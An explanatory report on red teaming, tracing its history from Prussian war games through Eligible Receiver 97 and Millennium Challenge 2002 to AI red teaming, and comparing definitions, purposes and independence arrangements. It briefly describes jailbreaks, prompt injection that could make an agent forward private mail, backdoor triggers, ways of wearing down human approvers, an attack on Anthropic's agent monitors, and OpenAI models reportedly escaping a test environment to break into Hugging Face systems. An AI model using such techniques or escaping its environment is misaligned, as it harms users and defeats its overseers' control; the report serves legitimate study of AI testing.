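# Red teaming of AI systems: what the red team is for, and how its role differs from a security red team's

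## Where red teams came from and how AI took up the name

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to act or think like its adversary, so that the organisation can fix the weaknesses the team finds. The practice began in military planning, moved into computer security, and spread to artificial intelligence (AI) from about 2018. The name now covers several rather different jobs.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* talk, Micah Zenko, who wrote a book about red teams, described how one security red teamer works. The man walks into an office building wearing a shirt that reads "your company's IT guy", with a matching card and a forged letter from the company's head of information security. The staff let him in, and a small camera on his body sends the video to the chief executive's screen. Zenko said the man gets in everywhere he goes.

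A tester on an AI red team may open a chat window, type the messages that a person in distress might send, and read the chatbot's answers. Microsoft lists a test of this kind among the case studies from its own AI red team. The tester doesn't have to break in, because any customer can use the chatbot, and the person the tester plays isn't hostile. The test examines how the system behaves towards someone who is already allowed in, whereas a security red team tests whether an intruder can get in.

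In a security red-team exercise, the blue team defends the system under test. The white team is the handful of people who know about the exercise, supervise it and can stop it. Everyone else, often including the blue team, has to treat the attack as real.

### War games and the colour red

The origins of red teaming are usually traced to Prussia. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel ("war game"), a tabletop game by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red pieces for the enemy. The paper says the army adopted the game in 1812, but that is when the father made his version for the king. The army adopted the son's version in 1824. In the son's game, two sides gave written orders to an umpire, whose job was similar to that of a white team today. The umpire moved the pieces, showed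 each side only what its troops could have seen, and ruled on the outcome.

The link between those red blocks and the modern phrase is less direct than it looks. According to the publisher Routledge, American planners in the early twentieth century gave each major country a colour: red for Great Britain, black for Germany and orange for Japan. The title of Friedman's *Blue versus Purple* (2017), a history of the US Naval War College, suggests that the college was still using purple for the Soviet Union in 1946.

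During the Cold War, red came to stand for the Soviet Union. Majumdar and colleagues recount that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet side and a blue team the American one. Zenko told the Council on Foreign Relations that the earliest public use of "red team" he could find dates from 1963. A columnist had described a strange game in the Pentagon, in which a red team started from an end result and worked backwards to how the department might have arrived there. The game concerned whether to buy a particular bomber, and the secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, called the team his devil's advocates. News accounts such as WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) are therefore broadly right to credit the Cold War US military with popularising the idea, which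 has at most a distant origin in Prussia.

### The devil's advocate and the tenth man

McNamara's team attacked an argument, not a building or a network. This kind of red team has its own origin stories, some of them wrong. The publisher's description of Zenko's *Red Team* (2015) calls the devil's advocate an eleventh-century Vatican official. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) dates the post to Pope Sixtus V in the late sixteenth century. The official, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, had to assemble every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. The later date is safer because it is tied to a specific pope and office.

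The most popular origin story is about an Israeli rule that when nine people around a table agree, the tenth has a duty to disagree. William Kaplan (2017), in *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role*, presented "The Tenth Man" as a product of the inquiry into the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, when Israeli intelligence failed to foresee an attack by Egypt and Syria.

Kuperwasser, who ran the research division of Israeli military intelligence for five years, describes a standing devil's advocate office in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers whom the analysts respect write papers against the analysts' assessments and send them straight to the director and the main decision-makers. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion"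 memo, though few do, and neither the office's papers nor these memos depend on how many people agree.

INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* confirms that Israel set up its devil's advocate office after the 1973 intelligence failure and has kept it for five decades. It reviews a history whose writers had access to internal documents and prefer to call the office a red team. Majumdar and colleagues call the idea of the tenth man somewhat fictionalised, and even the makers of The Tenth Man Podcast trace the name to Max Brooks's 2006 zombie novel *World War Z*.

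American intelligence tried to copy the role after the same war and failed. William Colby, then head of the CIA, wanted an automatic challenge to any consensus, and his staff spent most of 1974 working out how to provide one. Most of the managers they interviewed opposed the idea. Marchio reports two of their objections: an appointed dissenter drifts towards extreme positions because everyone knows he is playing a part, and a policymaker who receives a second answer cannot tell whether to believe it. The CIA set up a standing unit, the Red Cell, only after the 11 September 2001 attacks. By Zenko's account, it began with six or seven people, and its founders deliberately chose people without expertise in terrorism.

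### Computer security and Eligible Receiver 97

Red teams entered computer security by another route. Majumdar and colleagues write that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, pioneered red teams in the 1980s to test the security of classified systems. They also write that "tiger team" was an early name for groups of hired specialists who did much the same work, but they give few details of either. A 1997 exercise code-named Eligible Receiver made the method famous.

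The idea came from the NSA's director, Kenneth Minihan. Technicians in his previous command had kept detecting intrusions into military networks, and few senior officers cared. According to Fred Kaplan's *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military* (2016), Minihan needed a year to get permission for a real attack on those networks. The Pentagon's general counsel had to be sure that hacking military computers was legal even as a test. A 1990 presidential directive allowed it if the secretary of defence agreed in writing, which he did. The lawyers restricted the team to equipment and software that anyone could buy. A 1999 Los Angeles Times report, *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack*, adds that the team was to target only unclassified systems.

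The 25 or so attackers played hackers working for North Korea and Iran, trying to force Washington to lift sanctions. Declassified documents that Martelle (2018) published in *Eligible Receiver 97* show that the scenario also involved Cuba, a hijacked ship and hostages, so it went well beyond computers. Hardly anyone knew it was an exercise. An NSA lawyer who had to approve every step the team took was investigated for espionage because a security staff member noticed his odd hours and heavy use of an encrypted phone. One security officer then learned about the exercise but had instructions to keep investigating as if he hadn't.

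The team studied the networks for three and a half months. The planners had set aside two weeks for the attack, with two more in reserve, but it was over in four days. On the first day the team broke into the National Military Command Center, which would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, and others used "password" or "12345". NSA staff searched rubbish bins for more passwords. The server of the Joint Staff's intelligence directorate took longest to break into. Eventually a team member telephoned the office and said he was from the Pentagon's IT department and had to reset the passwords. The person who answered gave him the current one.

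On most machines the team only left a marker to show it had been there. On some it altered messages, sent false ones and reformatted disks. One officer emailed his commander that he no longer trusted his command-control, and the team intercepted that email too. Kaplan names only one effective response in the department, by a technical officer with a Marine unit in the Pacific who saw his server behaving strangely and pulled it offline on his own initiative. The team also found real intruders on the network, traceable to French internet addresses.

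Accounts differ on whether the team really broke into power grid computers. The Los Angeles Times reported that the team had secretly penetrated the computers that control electricity in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities, as well as emergency telephone networks. Kaplan and Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* both describe this part as a tabletop game, in which the players talk through an attack without carrying it out. The tabletop version is much more likely. The legal permission Kaplan describes was for military computers, and one of the documents Martelle published lists the "electronic attacks" on power systems among the exercise's fictional events. All the accounts describe the break-ins to the military networks as real.

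The main change afterwards was in who was responsible for defending the networks. When the team presented its results, with photographs of discarded password lists and recordings of the phone calls, the new deputy secretary of defence, John Hamre, asked who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody was. In December 1998 the department set up a joint task force to defend its networks. After several reorganisations, the task force's successor became part of US Cyber Command in 2010.

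Martelle writes that the exercise led directly to Cyber Command, which slightly overstates its role. The National Security Archive's *Joint Task Force* (2019) also cites a real attack on military computers in early 1998, which investigators code-named Solar Sunrise, and U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History* mentions foreign probing of government networks in the same years. The exercise came first, though, and it exposed a gap that no inspection of the software would have found.

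### From networks to language models

The AI systems that red teams now test are mostly language models, programs that have learned from a huge amount of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on models that developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Without that further training, a model may produce insults or instructions for making a weapon as readily as a recipe. Developers therefore add safeguards. They filter the model's inputs and outputs, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and train it to refuse certain requests.

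A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Someone might get forbidden instructions by asking for them as dialogue for a play. A prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a line telling the assistant to do something else. This can work because, according to Microsoft, models often struggle to tell instructions from the data they are supposed to work on. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. People in the field use both terms loosely.

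Prompt injection matters more for AI agents. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it browse the web, run programs or send messages as it works step by step towards a goal. A hidden line of text that would make a chatbot write nonsense might make an agent forward somebody's private mail.

Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The company describes it as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and "responsible AI", a label for harms from what a system says or does to people, whether or not anyone has broken into it. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some of its findings would have been familiar to any security tester. For example, one AI product for processing video used an outdated component with a well-known flaw, unrelated to the model, that an attacker could have exploited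 to gain higher privileges on the system.

Two papers from 2022 established the term "red teaming" in language-model research. In February, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to identify offensive replies. In August, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They paid people to try to get harmful answers from models, and released almost 39,000 of the attempts. In both projects, an attack consisted of text, and its success depended on a judgement about the reply. The researchers kept the name "red teaming", but their exercises left out much of what the NSA team had tested in 1997 because there was no network to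 enter and there were no defenders to surprise.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI then knew of red teaming unless they had a background in the military or cybersecurity. Within a year, the hacker conference DEF CON had hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet, and governments had started using the term. In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would red-team their models internally and externally before release. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its definition of red teaming is still used. An earlier red-team exercise was so secret that the NSA's own security staff mistook its lawyer for a spy, whereas the order's definition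 describes structured testing for flaws, often in collaboration with the system's developers.

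## What each tradition says a red team is for

A security red team tests how well an organisation can keep intruders out, detect those who get in, and respond. An AI red team mostly tests how a system behaves in use, whether or not the user is hostile. The official definitions reflect this difference, although most are not binding. NIST, the US standards agency, collects definitions from federal cybersecurity documents in its *Glossary* and warns readers not to treat most entries as "official" or "preferred".

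### The security definitions

CNSSI 4009 (2022), the US government's glossary for its national security systems, defines a red team as a group authorised to imitate how a potential adversary could attack an organisation or exploit its weaknesses. The team must show what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders (the blue team). It does this "in an operational environment", meaning on working systems with the usual staff around. The definition doesn't mention finding new vulnerabilities, so a team that got in with a stolen password and showed how long it took anyone to notice would have done its job.

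NIST's definition of a *red team exercise* comes from SP 800-53, the agency's catalogue of security controls. In the exercise, a simulated adversary tries to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes under realistic conditions. The exercise should produce a comprehensive assessment of the security of the organisation and its systems. In a hospital, that would include whether doctors could still treat patients during an attack. NIST's guidance on the same control, which ATO Pathways reproduces, allows the team to target people by email, telephone, conversation, or "shoulder surfing" (reading a screen over someone's shoulder). By that standard, the phone call that got the NSA team a password in 1997 was ordinary red-team work.

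A penetration test is narrower than a red-team exercise. In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, NIST describes a penetration test as a specialised assessment of systems or single components. Skilled testers look for vulnerabilities that an adversary could exploit, within limits of time, resources and skill. CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security controls, similarly says that penetration testers start from vulnerabilities and show how an adversary could use them, while a red-team exercise covers the whole range of an organisation's policies, processes and defences.

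The line between penetration testing and red teaming isn't sharp. CIS gives setting up a hidden control channel inside the network as an example of a penetration test's goal, and a red team might well do the same. Eligible Receiver 97 shows the difference better. A penetration test could have found the computers with no password, but it probably wouldn't have shown that almost none of the defenders reacted or that nobody was in charge of fixing the problem.

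### The AI definitions

*Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's now-revoked order, defines AI red-teaming as structured testing for weaknesses in an AI system, "often in a controlled environment" and with the developers' help. Under this definition, dedicated red teams "most often" do the testing, using adversarial methods to find flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or undesirable behaviour, and risks from misuse.

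The words "often" and "most often" make the adversary, the controlled setting and the developers' help optional, so the only firm requirement is structured testing for flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law wrote that the order's definition is not limited to security and doesn't necessarily require adversarial attacks. Read literally, the definition would let a company call it red teaming when it puts a fixed list of questions to its chatbot. The definition also leaves out the blue team and doesn't require a tester who finds a flaw to show how it would harm anyone.

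CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, has published a different account. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa define the practice as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They treat it as part of the software testing that engineers have done for more than four decades, and argue that the features people think are special to AI were already present in other software. Software could already kill people. Faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Software also had to cope with unexpected situations, as automatic brakes do when a pedestrian steps out. Some ordinary bugs, like the one in the Therac-25, appear on one run and not on the next.

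These examples support the claim that testing software for harm is nothing new. They give less reason to call it red teaming, because neither the radiotherapy machine nor the brakes had an adversary. If AI red teaming belongs with that kind of work, then much of it is safety testing that borrows the name "red teaming". The term "third-party" is also a problem because, taken strictly, it would exclude Microsoft's AI red team, which tests Microsoft's own products.

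AI companies define red teaming loosely. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines it as using people or AI to explore the potential risks of a new system in a structured way. This definition doesn't mention an adversary. NVIDIA describes the red teaming of language models as manual work that looks for the limits of a system and is never malicious. That description fits poorly with automated red teaming, in which, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), one model typically attacks a second and a third judges the result.

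OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, has the broadest definition. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, how developers have built it into a product, the underlying infrastructure, and how the whole system behaves in use. The aim is to find gaps in user safety, operator security, the trust of users and partners, and performance. OWASP keeps the steps of a traditional exercise, from scouting the target to copying data out of it, and adds tests for bias, toxic language and made-up facts. It also advises everyone involved to agree on the scope beforehand, because "red teaming" means different things to different people.

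That advice applies within OWASP as well. Its red-teaming guide includes performance gaps among the things a red team should uncover. *AI security testing*, from another OWASP project, treats model performance checks as a separate activity and also excludes conventional penetration testing. A client who asked for "red teaming as OWASP describes it" could therefore get either of two rather different services.

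### What people do under the name

Definitions of AI red teaming cover nearly everything that can go wrong with an AI system, but the work has often consisted of typing prompts into a chatbot.

At the DEF CON competition in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. One challenge was to get a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem, and another was to get it to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that year that events like this had narrowed red teaming to prompting, which is closer to stress-testing software than to what a security red team does. The narrow version leaves out attackers who steal the model or the data it can reach, as well as AI systems that don't work with text. CSET found that some companies did more. Google's red team, for example, had tried to copy models and to plant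 backdoors, which make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger word.

The narrow version of red teaming persists. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many buyers still struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only run a packaged set of jailbreaks. OWASP wrote its *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* partly to help buyers recognise "jailbreak-only" offers.

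The best evidence on how researchers see red teaming comes from the interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026). The 22 participants build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful replies from a model. Twenty of them saw red teaming as exploration, in which the job is to search an endless range of possible prompts efficiently for ones that work. They judged their methods by attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced the forbidden result), how much of the range of prompts they had covered, and how varied the attacks were.

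The other two saw red teaming as a way to detect inappropriate content. One studied users who tricked a chatbot into hate speech, and the other studied replies that contradicted each other during a conversation. Both started from fixed labels of what counted as harmful and measured how well their results matched them. Nineteen of the 22 worked only with single prompts, although several knew that a model may refuse a blunt request and then comply over a longer conversation. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming.

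Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the two views to participants' backgrounds. They say people from reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error) explore, while people from language processing classify. Their own numbers don't fit this very well. Fourteen participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, and only four named machine learning or reinforcement learning as their background, so most of the language specialists must have been among the explorers. A likelier explanation is that papers in the field report attack success rate, so everyone who wants to publish there learns to search for successful attacks.

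The sample also limits how far the interview findings apply to the practice as a whole. The researchers found participants through public datasets and papers, and left out work on security exploits. Fifteen participants were PhD students, and only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The interviews are good evidence about academic research on jailbreaks, but they can't show what a company's red team does day to day.

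*Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, includes more people in industry, who also disagree with each other. Two participants at firms that test other companies' models described their work as simulating an adversary to find technical risks. A participant at a large social media platform oversaw a system that writes comments under users' posts. That team worked from a fixed list of keywords, which is close to content moderation applied to machine-written comments.

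### Six purposes

The traditions are easier to compare by purpose than by definition. The term "red teaming" covers six purposes, and each calls for a different kind of exercise.

| Purpose | Security red team | AI red team |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown failures | Secondary: the team may need only one way in | Main purpose |
| Showing what an attack would cost | Main purpose | Sometimes, mostly for products and agents |
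| Testing detection and response | Main purpose | Rarely |
| Measuring how well safeguards hold | Partly: penetration tests do more of this | Main purpose |
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | No | Yes, at some leading developers |
| Challenging assumptions | Indirectly | Indirectly |

Finding unknown failures is the purpose closest to the executive order's definition. No design document lists everything an AI model might say, so testers have to search for failures. Security red teams find unknown failures too, but they can stop looking once they have a route to their target.

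It is hard for an AI red team to show what harm an attack would do. When the NSA team told the Pentagon that it had reached the command centre that transmits the president's orders, the danger was obvious. A jailbroken answer about explosives, however, may be wrong or useless. One participant interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said that jailbreaks "aren't always as harmful as they seem". The harm is clearer when the AI can take actions, as an agent can.

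Detection and response hardly come up in the AI definitions, yet AI companies have defenders, such as the staff who look for misuse and close accounts. A red team could test them by opening an account, behaving like a criminal for a month and seeing whether anyone noticed. This would be closer to the CNSSI definition than most of what AI companies call red teaming.

Tests of safeguards and tests of dangerous capabilities are easy to confuse because both may involve asking a model for help with a weapon. A safeguard test shows whether an attacker could get past the refusals and filters, while a capability test shows how much the attacker would gain by doing so. OpenAI notes that testers who get an early model without its safeguards can assess the risks of its new abilities, but won't necessarily find gaps in the safeguards planned for it. A failed attack on a finished product doesn't show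 that the model lacks a dangerous capability, because the model may have refused to give an answer it could produce.

McNamara's devil's advocates challenged assumptions, a purpose that none of the definitions above includes. Security red teams do this indirectly. For example, a chief executive who believes that the front desk stops strangers will stop believing it after watching a video of a stranger walking past it. Direct attacks on a plan or an argument come mostly from red teams that examine organisations.

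The purposes also conflict. A team testing detection has to hide from the defenders, while the executive order's testers often work alongside the developers. A team that wants to measure safeguards reliably should repeat the same attacks on each version of a model, but while doing so it isn't looking for anything new.

### Audits, benchmarks and capability research

An audit compares an organisation or a system with written requirements. An auditor might ask whether a company has a rule against giving out passwords by phone and has trained its staff in it. A red team would phone the staff and ask for a password. Even a thorough audit may miss a weakness that the writers of the requirements never thought of. Some AI red teaming is closer to an audit than to an attack. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, for instance, worked on checking whether models met the requirements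 of the European Union's AI Act.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for comparing models. Red teamers can change their approach after each answer and can attack the whole product. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's team, describes AI red teaming as an effort to go beyond safety benchmarks for models by emulating real attacks on complete systems. *Reality Check* (2025) draws a similar contrast and adds that red teaming can simulate real use to check whether existing safety measures work.

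However, red teaming often turns into benchmarking. OpenAI uses the results of its red-team campaigns to build automated tests that it can repeat on later models. Researchers do the same with public datasets. AdvBench, a set of 500 adversarial strings from 2023, became a standard source of harmful requests, and people who reuse it also adopt its makers' idea of what counts as harm. Two interview participants complained that such datasets contain many versions of the same request. Running such a dataset on a new model is useful but involves little exploration.

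Capability elicitation means testing to find the most a model can do, whether or not its safeguards would block it. The testers try to help the model succeed. They may give it better tools, more time or expert advice, because a real attacker could do the same.

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) equates red teaming with "adversarial testing" that measures and increases the safety and security of systems. The company's current *Frontier Red Team* page describes the team's job as stress-testing AI systems to learn the full extent of their capabilities and to anticipate what comes next. In one project on the team's blog, Anthropic reported that language models without special training in cybersecurity could carry out multistage attacks on networks with dozens of machines once they had the right toolkit. The project tested how well the models could do a security red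 team's job.

Results like these help a company decide what to release and to whom. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that the company's models were approaching, and in some cases exceeding, undergraduate-level skill in cybersecurity. Anthropic judged that they didn't yet add substantially to national security risks. By April 2026, Anthropic was limiting the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

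The weapons and hacking research is arguably red teaming, since it estimates what an adversary could do with the model. Other work under the team's name is further from red teaming on any definition. The team's page lists a project that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to prove security properties of more than 100 open-source software libraries, and another on the origins of a cryptographic standard. Its blog describes an experiment in which Claude ran a small automated shop in the company's office for about a month, to study what happens when AI runs a business.

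### Cases that blur the contrast

The two practices have mostly remained separate. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. None of the security papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software. Sinha and colleagues consider emulating an adversary the defining feature of red teaming, and want the two kinds of team to merge. They acknowledge that security red teams are mainly concerned with harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, while AI red teams also look at harm to users' mental health and to society.

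Some work already belongs to both traditions. CISA includes AI systems in the scope of its security red teaming and, according to Spring and Bawa, has begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models. In another example, Microsoft's AI red team found an outdated component in a video product. Google's attempts to copy its own models protect the company from theft more than they protect users from a model's answers.

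The two traditions differ least when the target is an AI agent. OWASP recommends that testers choose an attacker's goal, such as stealing data or gaining higher privileges, and pursue it over several sessions by whatever route works. It also suggests testing the people who approve an agent's actions, for example by making a request look urgent or by sending so many requests that the approver stops reading them. An AI red team that does this is testing staff and procedures, as the NSA did with its phone call.

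In ordinary security testing the adversary is outside the software, but when a model is misaligned, meaning it acts against its developers' intentions, the model itself may be the adversary. Sinha and colleagues see a parallel in how security teams plan for insider threats, where the danger comes from an employee who already has access.

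## Who the red team answers to

People who build a system are badly placed to attack it. They tend to test the uses they expect and miss others. They also have less incentive to find a serious flaw, because it would mean more work for them and perhaps a late release. Organisations therefore usually have somebody else attack the system.

How separate that somebody should be is harder to say. A hired firm may want the developer's next contract, while an employee may have a direct line to the board. It helps to split independence into parts that an outsider could check:

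- who appoints the team and pays it
- who decides what it may test, and whether they can change that halfway through
- what access it gets to the system, the documents and the staff
- who may edit, delay or withhold its report
- what protects its members from dismissal, a closed account or a lawsuit

### Why red teams fail

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defence, reviewed how the defence department used red teams, and its chairman called the record "mixed at best". The board's report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), lists five typical causes of failure. Some teams don't take the job seriously, and committee members who had served on red teams said they had rarely received a clear objective. Some lose their independence, either because the bureaucracy captures them or because they try to guess what the sponsor wants to hear.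 Others are too far removed from the decision-makers, or have too little contact with the people whose plan they are challenging. Finally, a team may leak its findings and lose the decision-makers' trust.

Only one of these causes is a lack of independence, and two come from too much distance. The board therefore asked for "independence with accountability". The team shouldn't be subordinate to the programme it challenges, but it owes someone senior a timely and confidential answer. It also needs "top cover", meaning support from high enough up that people have to consider its findings, even if they reject them.

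The board's best example was a US Navy programme that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. It started in the early 1970s and was still running thirty years later. The team had stable funding and could see the details of the submarine programme. It reported to a senior official who was outside that programme's management and had the power to order changes.

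A missile defence programme took nearly the opposite approach. It asked groups of about six young officers and engineers, who were given no classified information, to design ways of defeating American defences. Using commercial electronics and ordinary machine tools, they built several devices that worked in flight tests. Even so, the board couldn't tell whether the programme had much effect on missile defence. These are experienced people's judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest that a good attack achieves little unless someone with authority is waiting for the result.

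### Millennium Challenge 2002

The year before the board reported, the US military ran a $250 million war game in which the sponsor overruled the red team. Congress had required the exercise, which tested a new way of fighting called "rapid decisive operations". It involved more than 13,500 people and combined computer simulation with live troops. US Joint Forces Command, which ran it, called it the country's largest joint experiment to date.

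*Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with most of the senior officials and from the command's own report. General Buck Kernan, the head of the command, personally chose Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, to lead the 90 people playing an unnamed enemy in a scenario set in 2007, against an American side of 350. Van Riper had complained that an earlier exercise was unfair, and Kernan said publicly beforehand that this time the red team could win.

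The blue team opened with an ultimatum to surrender. Van Riper expected an attack, so when an aircraft carrier and its escorts came within range, he struck first with missiles and speedboats full of explosives. Zenko reports that the simulated attack sank 19 American ships, including the carrier, and Van Riper said it took "five, maybe ten minutes".

Kernan still had real paratroopers and marines waiting to practise a landing, and they were available for only 36 hours, so he told the white cell, the exercise's umpires, to refloat the ships. In his own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), Van Riper wrote that the umpires ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or a landing ship. They had based the figure on the minimum number of ships blue needed to continue.

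The umpires then ordered the red team to leave its air defences in the open and forbade it to shoot at the transport aircraft bringing in blue's troops. They also changed the rules for night fighting so that only blue could start a battle on land. By Van Riper's count, blue fired 67 more interceptor missiles of one type than it could have had by the scenario's date. On 29 July the exercise director began sending orders straight to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser, and blue then achieved most of its aims.

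The problem was that the sponsor could change the scope during the exercise, and the umpires took orders from the command whose ideas were being tested. Appointment wasn't the problem, since Kernan had picked a known sceptic. Access wasn't either, because although the red team couldn't see blue's information, a real enemy couldn't have seen it.

The sponsor also controlled what happened to the findings. Van Riper gave six copies of his report to senior officers and heard nothing back. An email he had sent to colleagues then leaked to the *Army Times*. Officials replied that the exercise had validated all of its major concepts, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said it was not rigged. The command conceded in its final report that the red team's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted", but the public saw that report only years later. The Pentagon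 released part of Van Riper's report in 2024, eleven years after a researcher asked for it, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

Zenko considers the popular version of this story one-sided because it comes mostly from Van Riper, who already thought the new concepts were dangerous and set out to show it. Kernan also had good reason to refloat the ships, since the landing was a required part of the exercise and couldn't be delayed. His decision was defensible as long as the results still included the first defeat, but the later claim that the concepts had passed was much harder to defend. The Defense Science Board called the exercise "more demonstration than experiment". The defeated blue commander, B. B. Bell, nevertheless learned a good deal from it, and estimates that he later had at least 20 red teams set up.

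The leak complicates the board's list of failures. The board was right that leaks destroy trust, but the public also found out through a leak. A written agreement beforehand on who could publish what would have helped both sides.

### How the AI arrangements compare

AI developers have more control over their testers than Kernan had over his. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the leading companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays and what the public sees. The main testing arrangements differ in how much of that control the company gives up.

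| Arrangement | Who appoints and pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who controls the report | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Developer | Developer | Deepest | Developer | Depends on the employer |
| Invited or paid outside experts | Usually the developer | Developer, or both by negotiation | Varies, often for a short time | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
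| Government institutes | Government | Institute and developer, by agreement | By agreement | Depends on the agreement | Strong: staff work for the state |
| University labs with a Microsoft gift | University employs, Microsoft donates | Lab | None promised with the gift | Lab | No special terms announced |
| Researchers with no contract | Their own employer, or nobody | Researcher | What any customer gets | Researcher | Weakest |

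In-house teams depend on the developer for everything in the table, except that in some companies they have a reporting line that bypasses the product's managers. Outsiders often can't repeat these teams' work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety policy 50% on this point. The company promised to publish key materials from its evaluations, but the policy didn't require third parties to replicate the results.

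A red team hired from outside can still answer to the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose the "external" assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. OpenAI, for example, recruits and briefs its own outside testers.

In a newer arrangement, the outside evaluator works inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

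The second trial came after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, investigated at OpenAI for six days. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The heads of both companies have since promised independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has.

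Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the independence of these assessments. Charnock and colleagues sensibly suggest that the developer be allowed to remove sensitive information but not embarrassing findings, and that the evaluator tell readers whether the cuts affect the conclusions.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public bodies, so a developer can't threaten their funding, but they do need its cooperation. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* describes agreements that Microsoft made with both in 2026. When access depends on an agreement, a company that disliked one assessment could presumably offer less access for the next.

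### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) on 27 July 2026 and described it as an extension of its AI red team (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). EXTRA funds 18 university labs on six continents. It also includes a network of specialists, for instance in a particular language or type of attack, who can join Microsoft's tests directly.

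The two parts offer different kinds of independence. The university gifts are unrestricted, and Microsoft says it doesn't want to steer the research towards its products, so a lab can choose its own questions and publish what it finds. The gifts are small, however. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and Pistorius (2026) gives the same figure for Emily Tseng's lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 labs got that much, the total would be $450,000.

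The gifts support independent researchers, but they don't by themselves make anyone an independent tester of Microsoft's systems. The specialists in the second part will test those systems. Their independence will depend on the terms of their pay, access and right to publish, which Microsoft's announcement doesn't give.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

*Organization Matters* is one of the few studies of how pressure reaches AI red teamers. Its researchers interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, including company employees, hired testers, university researchers and an outside expert on risk. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals. They used the first two interviews to refine the questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. They then coded the transcripts and grouped the obstacles into resistance, inertia and "mediocracy".

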